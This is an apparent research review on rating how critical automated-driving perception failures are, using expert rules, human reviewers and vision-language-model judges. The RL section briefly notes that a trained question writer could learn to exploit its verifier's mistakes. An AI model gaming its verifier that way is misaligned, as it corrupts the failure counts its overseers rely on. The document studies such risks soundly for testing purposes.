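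Finally, people choose the thresholds and decide how to weigh one kind of error against another. A ghost that calls for gentle braking of 1.5 m/s² for 12 seconds has a false speed reduction of about 17.5 metres per second. One that calls for 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scores only about 9.5, although sudden braking may be more likely to cause a rear-end crash. A developer who replaced AB3DMOT with BEVFusion, the third system in the test, would have had 3,021 fewer critical ghost cars on nuScenes but 223 more critical missed cars. Someone has to decide whether avoiding about 14 ghosts justifies each additional miss.

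## Human judgement of criticality

People can also judge criticality instead of calculating it. Experts write rules that define critical situations, reviewers rate failures one at a time, and a panel or an extra reviewer settles disagreements.

### Writing rules for critical situations

An experienced driver slows down beside a row of parked cars because a child could step out between them. A measure such as time to collision registers the danger only once the child is in the road. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, therefore proposed collecting the circumstances that lead to such conflicts. They define these "criticality phenomena" as factors, or combinations of factors, associated with increased criticality, which is the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. Examples include heavy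 rain and a pedestrian hidden from view.

Experts can suggest a phenomenon from their own knowledge or find it in recorded traffic, and researchers then look for a plausible causal explanation. This method assumes that the number of phenomena is manageable and that the relevant ones will leave traces in the data as more is collected (Neurohr, 2021). If both assumptions hold, researchers can stop once their list explains all the conflicts they find. The method can miss a danger so rare that nobody has recorded it, because the list will look complete without it.

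Before software can search for a phenomenon, someone has to turn it into a formal rule. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, did this for 16 of about 300 phenomena that experts had described in ordinary language. Their rules rely on an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines categories such as "vehicle" and relations such as "drives", so that software can draw conclusions from them. One rule concerns cyclists who ride across a pedestrian crossing. Under German law, a cyclist has no right of way there unless they dismount. In plain words, the rule is:

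*Flag a cyclist who is on a pavement or similar surface in one scene and on a pedestrian crossing in the next, if a driver is on a path that would meet theirs.*

This rule depends on many smaller definitions. For example, a cyclist is a person riding a bicycle, and riding means being mounted on it. The woman in Tempe was pushing her bicycle, so she would count as a pedestrian, and a separate rule flags any pedestrian on a lane meant for vehicles. That rule would have matched her even away from a crosswalk, but only if the software had received a correct description of the scene. Westhofen and colleagues assume the software receives one, though Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian.

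People also have to choose thresholds. In these rules, heavy rain begins at 10 millimetres an hour, "near" means within 4 metres, and strong braking begins at 4.61 m/s². In one recording, a driver braked hard for a pedestrian who had been hidden behind parked cars, but stayed just below that threshold, so the software did not report strong braking. On the scale that Kaul and colleagues use for required braking, the same value would fall in the second-highest category. Other phenomena are too vague for an exact rule. For example, the rule for "misconduct" covers only a few definite cases, such as driving at night without lights.

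The rules also matched far too often. Westhofen and colleagues applied them to 16 short drone recordings of junctions in Aachen, about three minutes in total, and found an average of 628 matches per scene. Most were hidden lane markings and other road infrastructure, and hardly any were strong braking. A tester can't use such a list to find dangerous moments without knowing which phenomena precede danger.

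The researchers made a first attempt to find out whether cars and pedestrians that are hidden from each other are more likely to be on crossing paths. They examined 1,386 car-pedestrian pairs, of which eight were on paths that would cross. In seven of those eight pairs (88%), something had hidden the car and the pedestrian from each other at some point, compared with 846 of the other 1,378 (61%). Eight pairs are too few to establish a link, and being on crossing paths is not the same as having an accident. *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* describes a more direct approach, which uses German accident records to study factors that researchers suspect increase criticality.

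### CAIRO

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, adapted these ideas to perception failures in a tool called CAIRO. For Neurohr and colleagues, a phenomenon is a feature of traffic that can endanger any driver. Polavaram and colleagues, who built CAIRO, use "critical phenomena" for a detector's failure cases as well. The tool works as follows:

1. Two detectors draw boxes around objects. Faster R-CNN recognises a fixed list of categories, while Grounding DINO looks for whatever a text prompt names.
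2. A segmentation model outlines each object, and CLIP names the outlined regions. This can fill in details that the detectors missed.
3. Software measures each region's colour, size and distance, and works out how it relates to others, for example whether one object partly hides another.
4. The software stores the results in a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is an object and each link is a fact, such as "vehicle 1 is to the left of pedestrian 1".
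5. Experts write rules that describe critical phenomena.
6. A reasoner, a program that applies logical rules to stored facts, finds every match.
7. A validator changes the colour or size of one element and runs the detector again, to test whether that element caused the error.

People check the segments, refine the rules and resolve ambiguous conclusions. For example, one rule looks for a pushchair that is near a driving lane in one scene but absent from the next. It matched a pushchair that disappeared between consecutive video frames. The detector may have lost the pushchair, or something may have hidden it, so a person has to check which happened.

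Rules about missing things are harder to write. An ontology normally treats an unrecorded fact as unknown, so if the graph contains no licence plate for a car, the reasoner cannot conclude that the car has none. CAIRO relaxes this principle for selected features, which lets experts write a rule for cars without plates, but the rule will also match whenever the software fails to detect a plate.

In one test, the researchers added a picture of a stop sign to a large vehicle in a street scene, and Faster R-CNN missed the vehicle. CLIP still recognised the sign, and the reasoner matched a rule that flags a traffic sign if it is part of a heavily covered vehicle. The researchers then varied the sign's size. The detector found the vehicle when the sign was very small and over a range of larger sizes, but missed it at sizes in between.

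Because the rest of the scene stayed the same, this is good evidence that the sign caused the miss. The reason is less clear. Polavaram and colleagues suggest that the stop signs in the detector's training pictures may have varied too little in size and setting. But the sign came from earlier work on patterns designed to fool this detector, which could explain the miss without any gap in the training data.

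Another test shows how a matching rule can fail to explain an error. The detector recognised a car on a desert road with 97% confidence, and the reasoner reported two phenomena, disproportionate wheels and a missing licence plate. When the researchers used an image generator to replace the background, the detector classified the car as a person with 99% confidence, and the reasoner reported the same two phenomena along with missing lane markings. The wheels and the plate matched whether the detector was right or wrong, so they do not help predict the error, although Polavaram and colleagues take the repeated matches as a sign that the reasoner is reliable.

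Polavaram and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, not formal evaluations. They did not measure how many of a detector's failures CAIRO finds, how many of its matches are harmless, or whether two experts would write the same rules. They wrote the rules by hand, though they suggest a language model could help. The reasoner was also slow, averaging 865 seconds (more than 14 minutes) per frame, so 100 frames would take a full day. At that speed, CAIRO is practical for studying a few failures closely but not for sorting thousands.

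### Rating failures one at a time

A reviewer can rate how serious a failure is without following a formal rule. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this for every remaining mistake that a large Google image classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. The title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the classifier called a bagel.

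The researchers had a panel of five review 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had checked whether it was right. All five panellists judged these cases separately. They then discussed every picture they disagreed on, so that those in the minority could make their case, and took a final vote. In 140 of the 221 cases, they accepted the model's answer or found the original label wrong. After a second review of all the pictures, the researchers had removed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) because the answer was right, the case was unclear or the label was faulty.

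The panel rated the other 378 mistakes as major or minor. A mistake is major if someone who understands the categories would find it obviously wrong, and minor if it is subtler. For example, calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle is major, while confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog, is minor. The panel rated 155 mistakes (41%) as major. The share was 36% for a second, slightly more accurate classifier, but the difference could be due to chance.

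This scale measures how obvious a mistake is, not how much harm it could do. Mistaking dough for a puzzle is obviously wrong but harmless, while a subtle confusion between an edible mushroom and a poisonous one could be fatal. A company that ranked its failures this way would fix the most obvious ones first, however harmless. The ratings are more useful for finding indisputable errors. Vasudevan and colleagues selected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong classifiers made a major mistake, and published them as a test that future models should be able to pass. The best classifier they tried in 2022 got 42 right.

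Danger ratings exist for traffic scenes, but they describe the situation, not a detector's error. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, used ratings from 48 licensed drivers who had watched 1,376 short dashcam clips and rated each on a slider from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). Their answers covered the whole scale, so a yes-or-no question would have lost information. These drivers rated each clip by itself, whereas the workers in the PKL study by Philion and colleagues chose the more dangerous of two sets of errors.

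### Settling disagreements

The ImageNet panel found that discussion was worth the time. In some cases, one panellist noticed something that the other four had missed, and it changed the verdict. One picture showed a yellow car that the classifier had labelled a taxi, although only its colour suggested one. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and licence plate style. The classifier was right, but a majority vote without discussion could easily have gone against it.

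Experts can disagree even about when a danger begins. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, two experts removed confusing dashcam clips, leaving 42. Two others then marked the moment just before each hazard unfolded. The researchers discarded seven clips (17%) because the second pair's answers did not match closely enough. Timing affects any measure based on how long a driver has to react, though it is not the same as severity.

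Discarding disputed clips makes sense in a test for drivers, which needs clear answers. It is riskier for a company deciding which failures to repair, because a disputed failure may still be dangerous. The company could send such cases to another expert instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes this approach at Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service. Two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and if they disagree, a third decides. The third radiologist's time goes only to difficult cases, but nobody rechecks a tumour that the first two both missed. Chen and Howe cite earlier research which found that when one searcher misses a target, a second tends to miss it too.

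### Using ratings to choose training data

Human ratings could also influence what a model learns next. In active learning, software chooses unlabelled pictures for people to label, usually those the model is uncertain about or those that differ most from its training data. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, propose adding two human judgements, using traffic lights as their example.

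The person who labels a picture also rates its ambiguity on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". A picture is ambiguous if, for instance, it shows a red light for traffic turning right and a green one for traffic going straight on. The person then estimates how a misclassification would affect the risk of an accident, choosing between "negligible", "light", "severe" and "fatal". Unless the answer is "negligible", they also report anything that makes the light hard to identify, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera. The criticality score is:

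criticality = (f₁ × e₁ + f₂ × e₂ + … + fₙ × eₙ) × s

Here s is the severity score. Each f is 1 if the person reported that factor and 0 if not, and each e is the weight a safety expert assigned to that factor in advance. Suppose rain has a weight of 0.3, glare 0.5, and "severe" counts as 2. A picture rated "severe" with both rain and glare then scores (0.3 + 0.5) × 2 = 1.6.

Two small models learn to predict the ambiguity and severity ratings, and their predictions can replace the person's ratings once they are accurate enough. The software then chooses pictures by averaging four scores: criticality, ambiguity, the model's uncertainty and how much the picture differs from the training data.

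The formula has a serious gap because every f is 0 for a perfectly clear picture, which makes its criticality 0 even if the person chose "fatal". If a model confidently mistook a clear, ordinary red light for a green one, the picture would score low on all four measures and the software would be unlikely to select it, although this kind of unknown unknown most needs a human check.

Rajendran and colleagues also suggest weighting a model's accuracy by risk, giving each picture a weight from 1 to 4. If a model gets three pictures of weight 1 right and one picture of weight 4 wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 75%, but its weighted accuracy is 3/7, or 43%. The paper proposes an experiment but reports no results, so we don't know whether using the ratings would produce a safer model than using uncertainty alone.

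### Rare failures are easy to miss

People who search for something rare often overlook it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated X-rays of baggage. Volunteers' miss rate was about four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Later studies found the effect in trained professionals too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session.

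In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. The last row of the table shows the main results, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Task | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated baggage X-rays | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (1% of images) |
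| Mammograms | 12% (50% of cases in a test session) | 30% (normal screening) |
| Luggage game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (less than 0.15% of the time) |

Rarity may not explain all of these differences. The rare items in the game were different objects from the common ones and may have been harder to see. A test session also differs from a working day in ways other than the number of cancers.

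The clips that drivers rated for danger are the closest evidence for road scenes. In experiments that Song and Wolfe reanalysed, other drivers watched each clip for a third of a second and reported whether it showed a hazard that needed an immediate reaction. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in another. When drivers got feedback after each answer, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Even in the most dangerous quarter, the miss rate at least doubled when hazards were rare.

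Drivers were also less willing to call something a hazard when hazards were rare. Song and Wolfe calculated the danger rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a driver was equally likely to answer yes or no. Rarity raised this threshold by 0.30 when drivers got feedback, but by only 0.13 when they did not. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for people who review a detector's errors, because they usually get no feedback, since nobody else knows the answer. They can also look at a picture for longer than a third of a second. Still, a reviewer may judge an error differently after seeing 500 harmless ones than after seeing 50 dangerous ones.

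Some psychologists have found the opposite shift, in which people without feedback widen a category as examples of it become rare. A reviewer with few serious failures left to find would start to call milder ones serious. Song and Wolfe found no sign of this shift with road hazards.

How much the low-prevalence effect matters depends on what reviewers are looking for. The effect should be weak when they check whether an image generator's output is valid, because passes and failures are both common. It should be stronger when they search a detector's ordinary mistakes for the few that could cause a crash.

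### Following a wrong suggestion

Many tools give reviewers a suggested answer before the reviewers have formed their own. AdaVision predicts which outputs are wrong, and VISLIX explains groups of errors in words. People tend to accept such suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, an effect psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

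| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. Reviewers of perception errors may be less easily misled when the image shows an everyday object, since anyone can see whether a stop sign is there. Severity is harder to check by looking, so a suggested severity rating may influence reviewers more.

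One remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the suggestion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI system, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Blind first judgements therefore protect against bad suggestions but also lead reviewers to reject some good ones. They are most useful when the suggestions are unreliable or when testers need an independent measure of how often the software is wrong.

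### Seeding known failures

Testers can make rare failures seem more common by mixing known examples into the reviewers' work. Airport security services already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling screeners afterwards which ones were fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on students looking for rare letters among similar shapes. In an experiment that tracked their eye movements, the students found 68.0% of the rare letters without added examples and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

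When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the seeded examples were Ts, they found more Ts but no more Os. Eye movements showed that seeding drew their gaze towards shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often but did not make them inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. A team that seeds its review queue with missed pedestrians may therefore get better at spotting those but not missed stop signs. Seeding is least likely to help with failures that nobody has seen before, since nobody can supply examples of them.

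Chen and Howe compared seeding with the Australian system of double reading. Volunteers looked for a faint letter T that appeared in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the searchers spent the time saved on seeded images, which raised the share containing a T to 44%. Other reviewers then checked whatever the searchers had marked.

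Seeding probably led people to find more targets, but also to raise more false alarms. To see whether they had become better at telling the two apart, the researchers used a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of empty images reported as targets)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose 100 of a detector's 10,000 errors are critical. One reviewer flags 70 of the critical errors and 2% of the harmless ones, while another flags 84 of the critical errors and 5.7% of the harmless ones. Both have a d′ of about 2.6, so the second reviewer is no better at telling critical errors from harmless ones and is only more willing to flag an error as critical.

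Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that seeding gave a higher d′ than double reading, either with letters or with shapes that resembled tumours, and advised against a clinical trial. People also took longer with seeding. In the letter experiment, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was empty, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. But a lower threshold for flagging can be worthwhile when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the example above, the second reviewer finds 14 more critical failures but also flags 366 more harmless ones. A safety team might accept that, but a screening service might not, because it has to call patients back for further tests.

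### Other remedies

Researchers have tried many other ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, with little success. Becker and colleagues review attempts that include forcing people to wait before they answer, filming them, showing half of the display at a time, and pointing out areas they have not yet looked at. None of these removed the effect. Having two people search has produced mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which the only successful method was to insert bursts of work with many targets and feedback, and this also increased false alarms.

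Rewards may help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected them faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, though rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions would be an easy remedy to test.

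Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of reporting whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target. A tester could similarly ask reviewers to pick the most dangerous error from each batch of 20, so that they wouldn't need a yes-or-no threshold during the search. They would need one again when deciding which of the chosen errors were dangerous enough to delay a launch.

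## Vision-language models as judges and testers

Testers can also use a vision-language model, called a judge, to make the four decisions about a candidate failure. Some researchers let models choose the tests too.

### The case for handing over the decisions

The most obvious advantage of model judges is scale. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a tool that produced 148,314 candidate failures in its main experiment. One person spending half a minute on each would need more than 1,200 hours to check them. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's verdict on a robot video costs about three cents and takes about seven seconds. A model can also judge many videos at once.

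A model judge can also avoid some weaknesses of human reviewers. For instance, if a tester sends it each picture separately, a long run of harmless errors cannot affect its next verdict.

A judge doesn't have to see better than the model under test, because the tester can give it an easier task. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle. The best model they tried scored 49.7%, and adults scored 94.1%. But when a model from the same family only had to compare an image generator's drawn solution with a correct one, it agreed with human annotators on 269 of 280 pictures (96.1%). Going by the published figures, a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have agreed on roughly three quarters of the pictures. With the correct solution to compare against, the model closed most of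 the gap between that baseline and full agreement.

### How VLTest confirms a failure

VLTest tests models that answer a question about a picture or decide whether a text describes it correctly. It is a black-box method and works as follows:

1. It starts with a picture, a text and the correct answers from an existing dataset. It passes the picture through an image generator that compresses and rebuilds it, and drops it if rebuilding changes the correct answer or the tested model gets it wrong.
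2. It makes variants of the picture by swapping the generator's most frequent visual building blocks for others, and variants of the text by paraphrasing it and replacing words.
3. Automatic filters remove variants that probably change the correct answer.
4. The tool tests each change alone, then pairs altered pictures with altered texts. An output that differs from the stored answers becomes a candidate failure.
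5. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, receives the original input, its correct answers and the altered input. Without seeing the tested model's output, it decides whether the altered input keeps its answer, has a different answer or is invalid. It can also abstain.
6. In a separate call, the judge receives the output as well and decides whether it is correct.
7. The tool confirms a failure only if the answer stayed the same and the output is wrong.

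In one example, the question was "What color are the donuts?" and the correct answer was brown. VLTest slightly changed the shading of the donuts and reworded the question. The tested model still answered "brown" after either change alone, but answered "yellow" after both.

The table shows the judge's verdicts on candidates from six pairings of a model and a task.

| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
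|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| The correct answer had changed | 21,961 | 14.8% |
| Invalid input, or the judge abstained | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| The output was correct after all | 2,053 | 1.4% |

An autoencoder could not have found the second group. Checking each change separately is also not enough, because in 8.3% of the candidates with both a picture change and a text change, neither change alone altered the correct answer, but the two together did.

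The order of the judge's two decisions matters because "yellow" is wrong only if the doughnuts are still brown. A judge that saw "yellow" first might look for yellow in the shading, conclude that the correct answer had changed, and discard a real failure. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they saw an incorrect rating before forming their own. Hiding the output also prevents the opposite error, in which an odd answer makes the judge too likely to mark the model wrong. Duan and colleagues did not test a judge that saw everything at once, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

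Separating the decisions also reveals inconsistent judgments. For 2.8% of the candidates with both changes, the judge labeled the original answer as still correct for an input with only one change, then marked that same answer wrong when the tested model gave it. The tool rejects these candidates.

### What the precision figure leaves out

To check the judge, nine graduate students labelled samples of the confirmed failures. Two students judged each failure independently, and a third settled disagreements. They decided on the correct answer before seeing the model's output and did not know the judge's verdict. They agreed that 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures VLTest's main version reported were real, depending on the task and the kind of failure. The samples were small, so these figures are uncertain, and the lowest has a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 97%.

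This figure is the judge's precision, which doesn't show how many real failures the judge rejected. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 900 real failures, and a judge confirms 500, of which 460 are real. Its precision is 92%, but it has rejected 440 real failures.

Duan and colleagues therefore had the students check 200 rejected candidates as well. The students agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections, depending on the task and the reason for rejection. Each rate comes from only 20 candidates, so where the students agreed with 17 of 20 rejections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. If the observed rates held for all 24,762 rejected candidates with both changes, the judge wrongly discarded roughly 1,200 to 3,700, which would be few compared with the about 85,000 it accepted. The students did not check rejected candidates with only one change.

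Some failures never reach the judge. The filters removed 9% to 16% of the variants whose correct answer had not changed, though this figure is based on the judge's own verdicts, so the true one may differ. VLTest also ignores any output that matches the stored answers. If the new shading made the doughnuts yellow and the model still answered "brown", VLTest would count that as a pass.

The experiments used everyday photographs reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, and most of the tested models were small or several years old. The results provide no direct evidence about street scenes, where a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels.

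### Judging a robot from video

VLTest's judge can compare each test with an original whose answer is known, while VISOR's judge gets only an instruction, such as "Pick up the orange", and the frames of a video. From these it decides whether the robot succeeded. Saurabh and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,032 simulated videos of robot arms, half of them showing successes. The table's shares of failures caught are calculated from the published precision and recall.

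| Task | GPT-4.1: successes recognised | GPT-4.1: failures caught | Gemini: successes recognised | Gemini: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 25% | 95% | 73% | 43% |
| Pick up an object | 54% | 84% | 84% | 46% |
| Put an object in a container | 74% | 98% | 65% | 82% |
| Put an object on a surface | 75% | 97% | 87% | 58% |

GPT-4.1 caught most failures but also marked many successful attempts as failures. Gemini was more lenient and missed more than half of the failures in two tasks. Both models sometimes marked an attempt as successful when the robot had only nearly finished or had handled the wrong object, such as a can of Coca-Cola instead of Pepsi. In a preliminary trial, four open models labeled every video a success.

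Testers could not have relied on the models' confidence here to decide which verdicts people should check. In the task of moving one object near another, GPT-4.1 gave its verdicts an average probability of 98%, but only about 60% were correct. Gemini's average was 99.99%, with about 58% correct. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of its error, counting errors about both success and quality, ranged from −0.02 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.05 to 0.31 for Gemini. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate or give more reliable probabilities.

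The models did worse at rating the robot's work as high, medium or low quality. Depending on the task, GPT-4.1 chose the right level 19% to 48% of the time and Gemini 21% to 30%. They often overlooked a brief collision or a shaky grip, especially if the object ended up in the right place. Judging how critical a driving error is would also require attention to brief events and small distances, so a model that can tell whether a collision occurred may still misjudge how dangerous the error was.

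### Writing a check instead of giving a verdict

A model can also write a program that decides whether a robot succeeded. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for robots in simulators, where software can look up the exact position of every object. The tool first breaks sample instructions into basic actions, such as opening, picking up and placing. It then writes a check for each action using the simulator's functions. For a new instruction, it combines these checks in the right order. To put a bottle in a fridge, the robot must open the fridge and pick up the bottle, in either order, before it places the bottle inside and closes the door. At each stage, one model writes a draft, others look for faults, and another accepts the draft or sends it back.

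The researchers generated checks ten times for each of 34 tasks, and 303 of the 340 results ran without an error. They applied these to 2,814 robot runs and compared the verdicts with those from checks handwritten by the simulators' developers. The two agreed on 91% of runs. The generated checks missed 97 of the 1,764 failures that the handwritten ones reported, and reported 166 failures that the handwritten ones did not.

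The handwritten checks were sometimes wrong. They look only at the final state, so they passed a robot that left a bottle outside a cabinet and then pushed it in by closing the door. The generated check counted this as a failure because the robot had never placed the bottle inside. The researchers attribute 48 disagreements to cases like this, but the paper's results for the tasks concerned add up to only 25. At least 93 of the 263 disagreements came from faults in the generated checks, such as naming the wrong object. The researchers attribute most of the rest to the simulators' physics. In one task, objects sometimes bounced out of a container after the robot had placed them there, and the generated check still counted a success. The researchers consider that verdict correct because a real object would have stayed put.

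The generated checks can also identify which step went wrong. The researchers watched videos of 336 failures and agreed with the checks about the first failed step in 78% of them, with 100% agreement in one simulator and 70% in the other. Overall agreement was 50% before they corrected two faulty simulator functions, one of which could treat an object resting on a table as lifted.

An engineer can read such a check before using it and reuse it on thousands of runs, while a judge like VISOR's has to assess each video separately. The approach suits perception tests in driving simulators, which also record where every object is. It cannot replace a judge for ordinary road footage, because nobody has recorded the true position of every pedestrian.

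### Models that propose and test weaknesses

GH-ESD tests a language model's suggestions on existing pictures, but other systems let a model make the pictures it needs. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, describe a system called SAIA, which looks for features that a vision model relies on when it should not:

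1. A language model that can also interpret images suggests a feature, such as a classroom background for a model that recognises teachers.
2. It generates or edits pictures to vary that feature, runs the vision model on them and revises its suggestion.
3. Once it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes descriptions of new pictures, some with the feature and some without. An image generator draws them.
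4. If the vision model's scores for the two sets differ enough, the search ends. Otherwise the system looks for an explanation and starts another round, up to a maximum of ten. Most searches take two to four.

The system tests its conclusion on new pictures, which avoids the mistake in the zebra example. The researchers evaluated it on 130 models with planted weaknesses of 18 types, and its conclusions became more accurate over successive rounds. But the planted weaknesses were simple. A program lowered the model's score whenever a chosen feature was missing, whereas a weakness learned from data may depend on several features at once.

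SAIA also reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. If this is true on real roads, the detector would be less reliable for people who cross elsewhere, like the woman in Tempe. But the evidence comes from generated pictures, and the scores may have fallen because the image generator draws pedestrians smaller or less clearly when the description doesn't mention a crosswalk. A tester could check by comparing how often the detector misses people of similar size in real footage with and without crosswalks.

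Other systems train the model that does the testing. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write questions that another gets wrong, while a third verifies the errors. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and covered 11 skills that no other method had tested. Because the training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, the question writer could learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, so people should check a sample of the failures before trusting such a count. *FuzzingRL* (2026) varies questions across 24 abilities. One of its tests checks whether a model reports five fingers on a hand that visibly has six.

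In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a strong vision-language model tests a small one and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses, each with a severity score and the questions that reveal it. The system chooses where to take its next picture from with this rule:

weight of an image source = 0.35 / number of sources + 0.65 × failure rate on that source

With four sources, one on which the small model fails 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.35, and one on which it fails 10% of the time gets 0.15. The system therefore uses the first more than twice as often but still uses the second. People supplied the first entries in the catalogue. Over successive rounds, the system rewrote all of them and added kinds of failure that no one had listed, such as garbled arithmetic. This is some evidence that a model can find failures its developers did not expect. However, the severity scores describe a model's weaknesses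 in answering questions, and a weakness that scores as severe may be harmless on the road.

### When the judge shares the blind spot

The main objection to all these systems is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If a detector mistakes a cyclist in fog for a signpost, a judge trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake and accept the output. Such errors reduce the number of real failures the judge finds, but they don't affect its precision because they never appear among the confirmed failures.

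Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that panel judges from all four model families tested favoured answers from their own family.

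Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

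Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

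These studies used text, and the correlations may be higher or lower for pictures. They could be higher because many vision-language models use the same few image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers. If an encoder loses a faint object, every model built on it may miss that object. Duan and colleagues avoided one popular encoder in VLTest's filters because two of the models they were testing were built on it.

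### Reducing the risk

Testers can choose a judge from a different family, as Duan and colleagues did. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. They had pairs of models judge the same written claims and measured how often both accepted a false one:

shared false acceptance = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

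Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. This rises to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36, the average measured within families, and to 8.2% with 0.26, the average across families. If two models from the same family each accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 4.2%, so using more accurate judges can reduce shared errors more than using judges from different families. The experiments read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Choosing different families reduced shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

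Giving the judge a correct answer for reference is more promising, because it no longer has to work out the answer. This probably helps to explain why the judges in VLTest and *Baby Vision* agreed with people more often than VISOR's did, although the tasks also differ. But if new shading leads both the tested model and the judge to report yellow doughnuts, the judge will still treat the correct answer as changed and reject a real failure. Duan and colleagues warn that the reference may also bias the judge the other way, towards deciding that an answer has stayed the same, and people did find missed changes among the judge's errors. The method also requires labelled originals, and most recordings from a test fleet have no labels.

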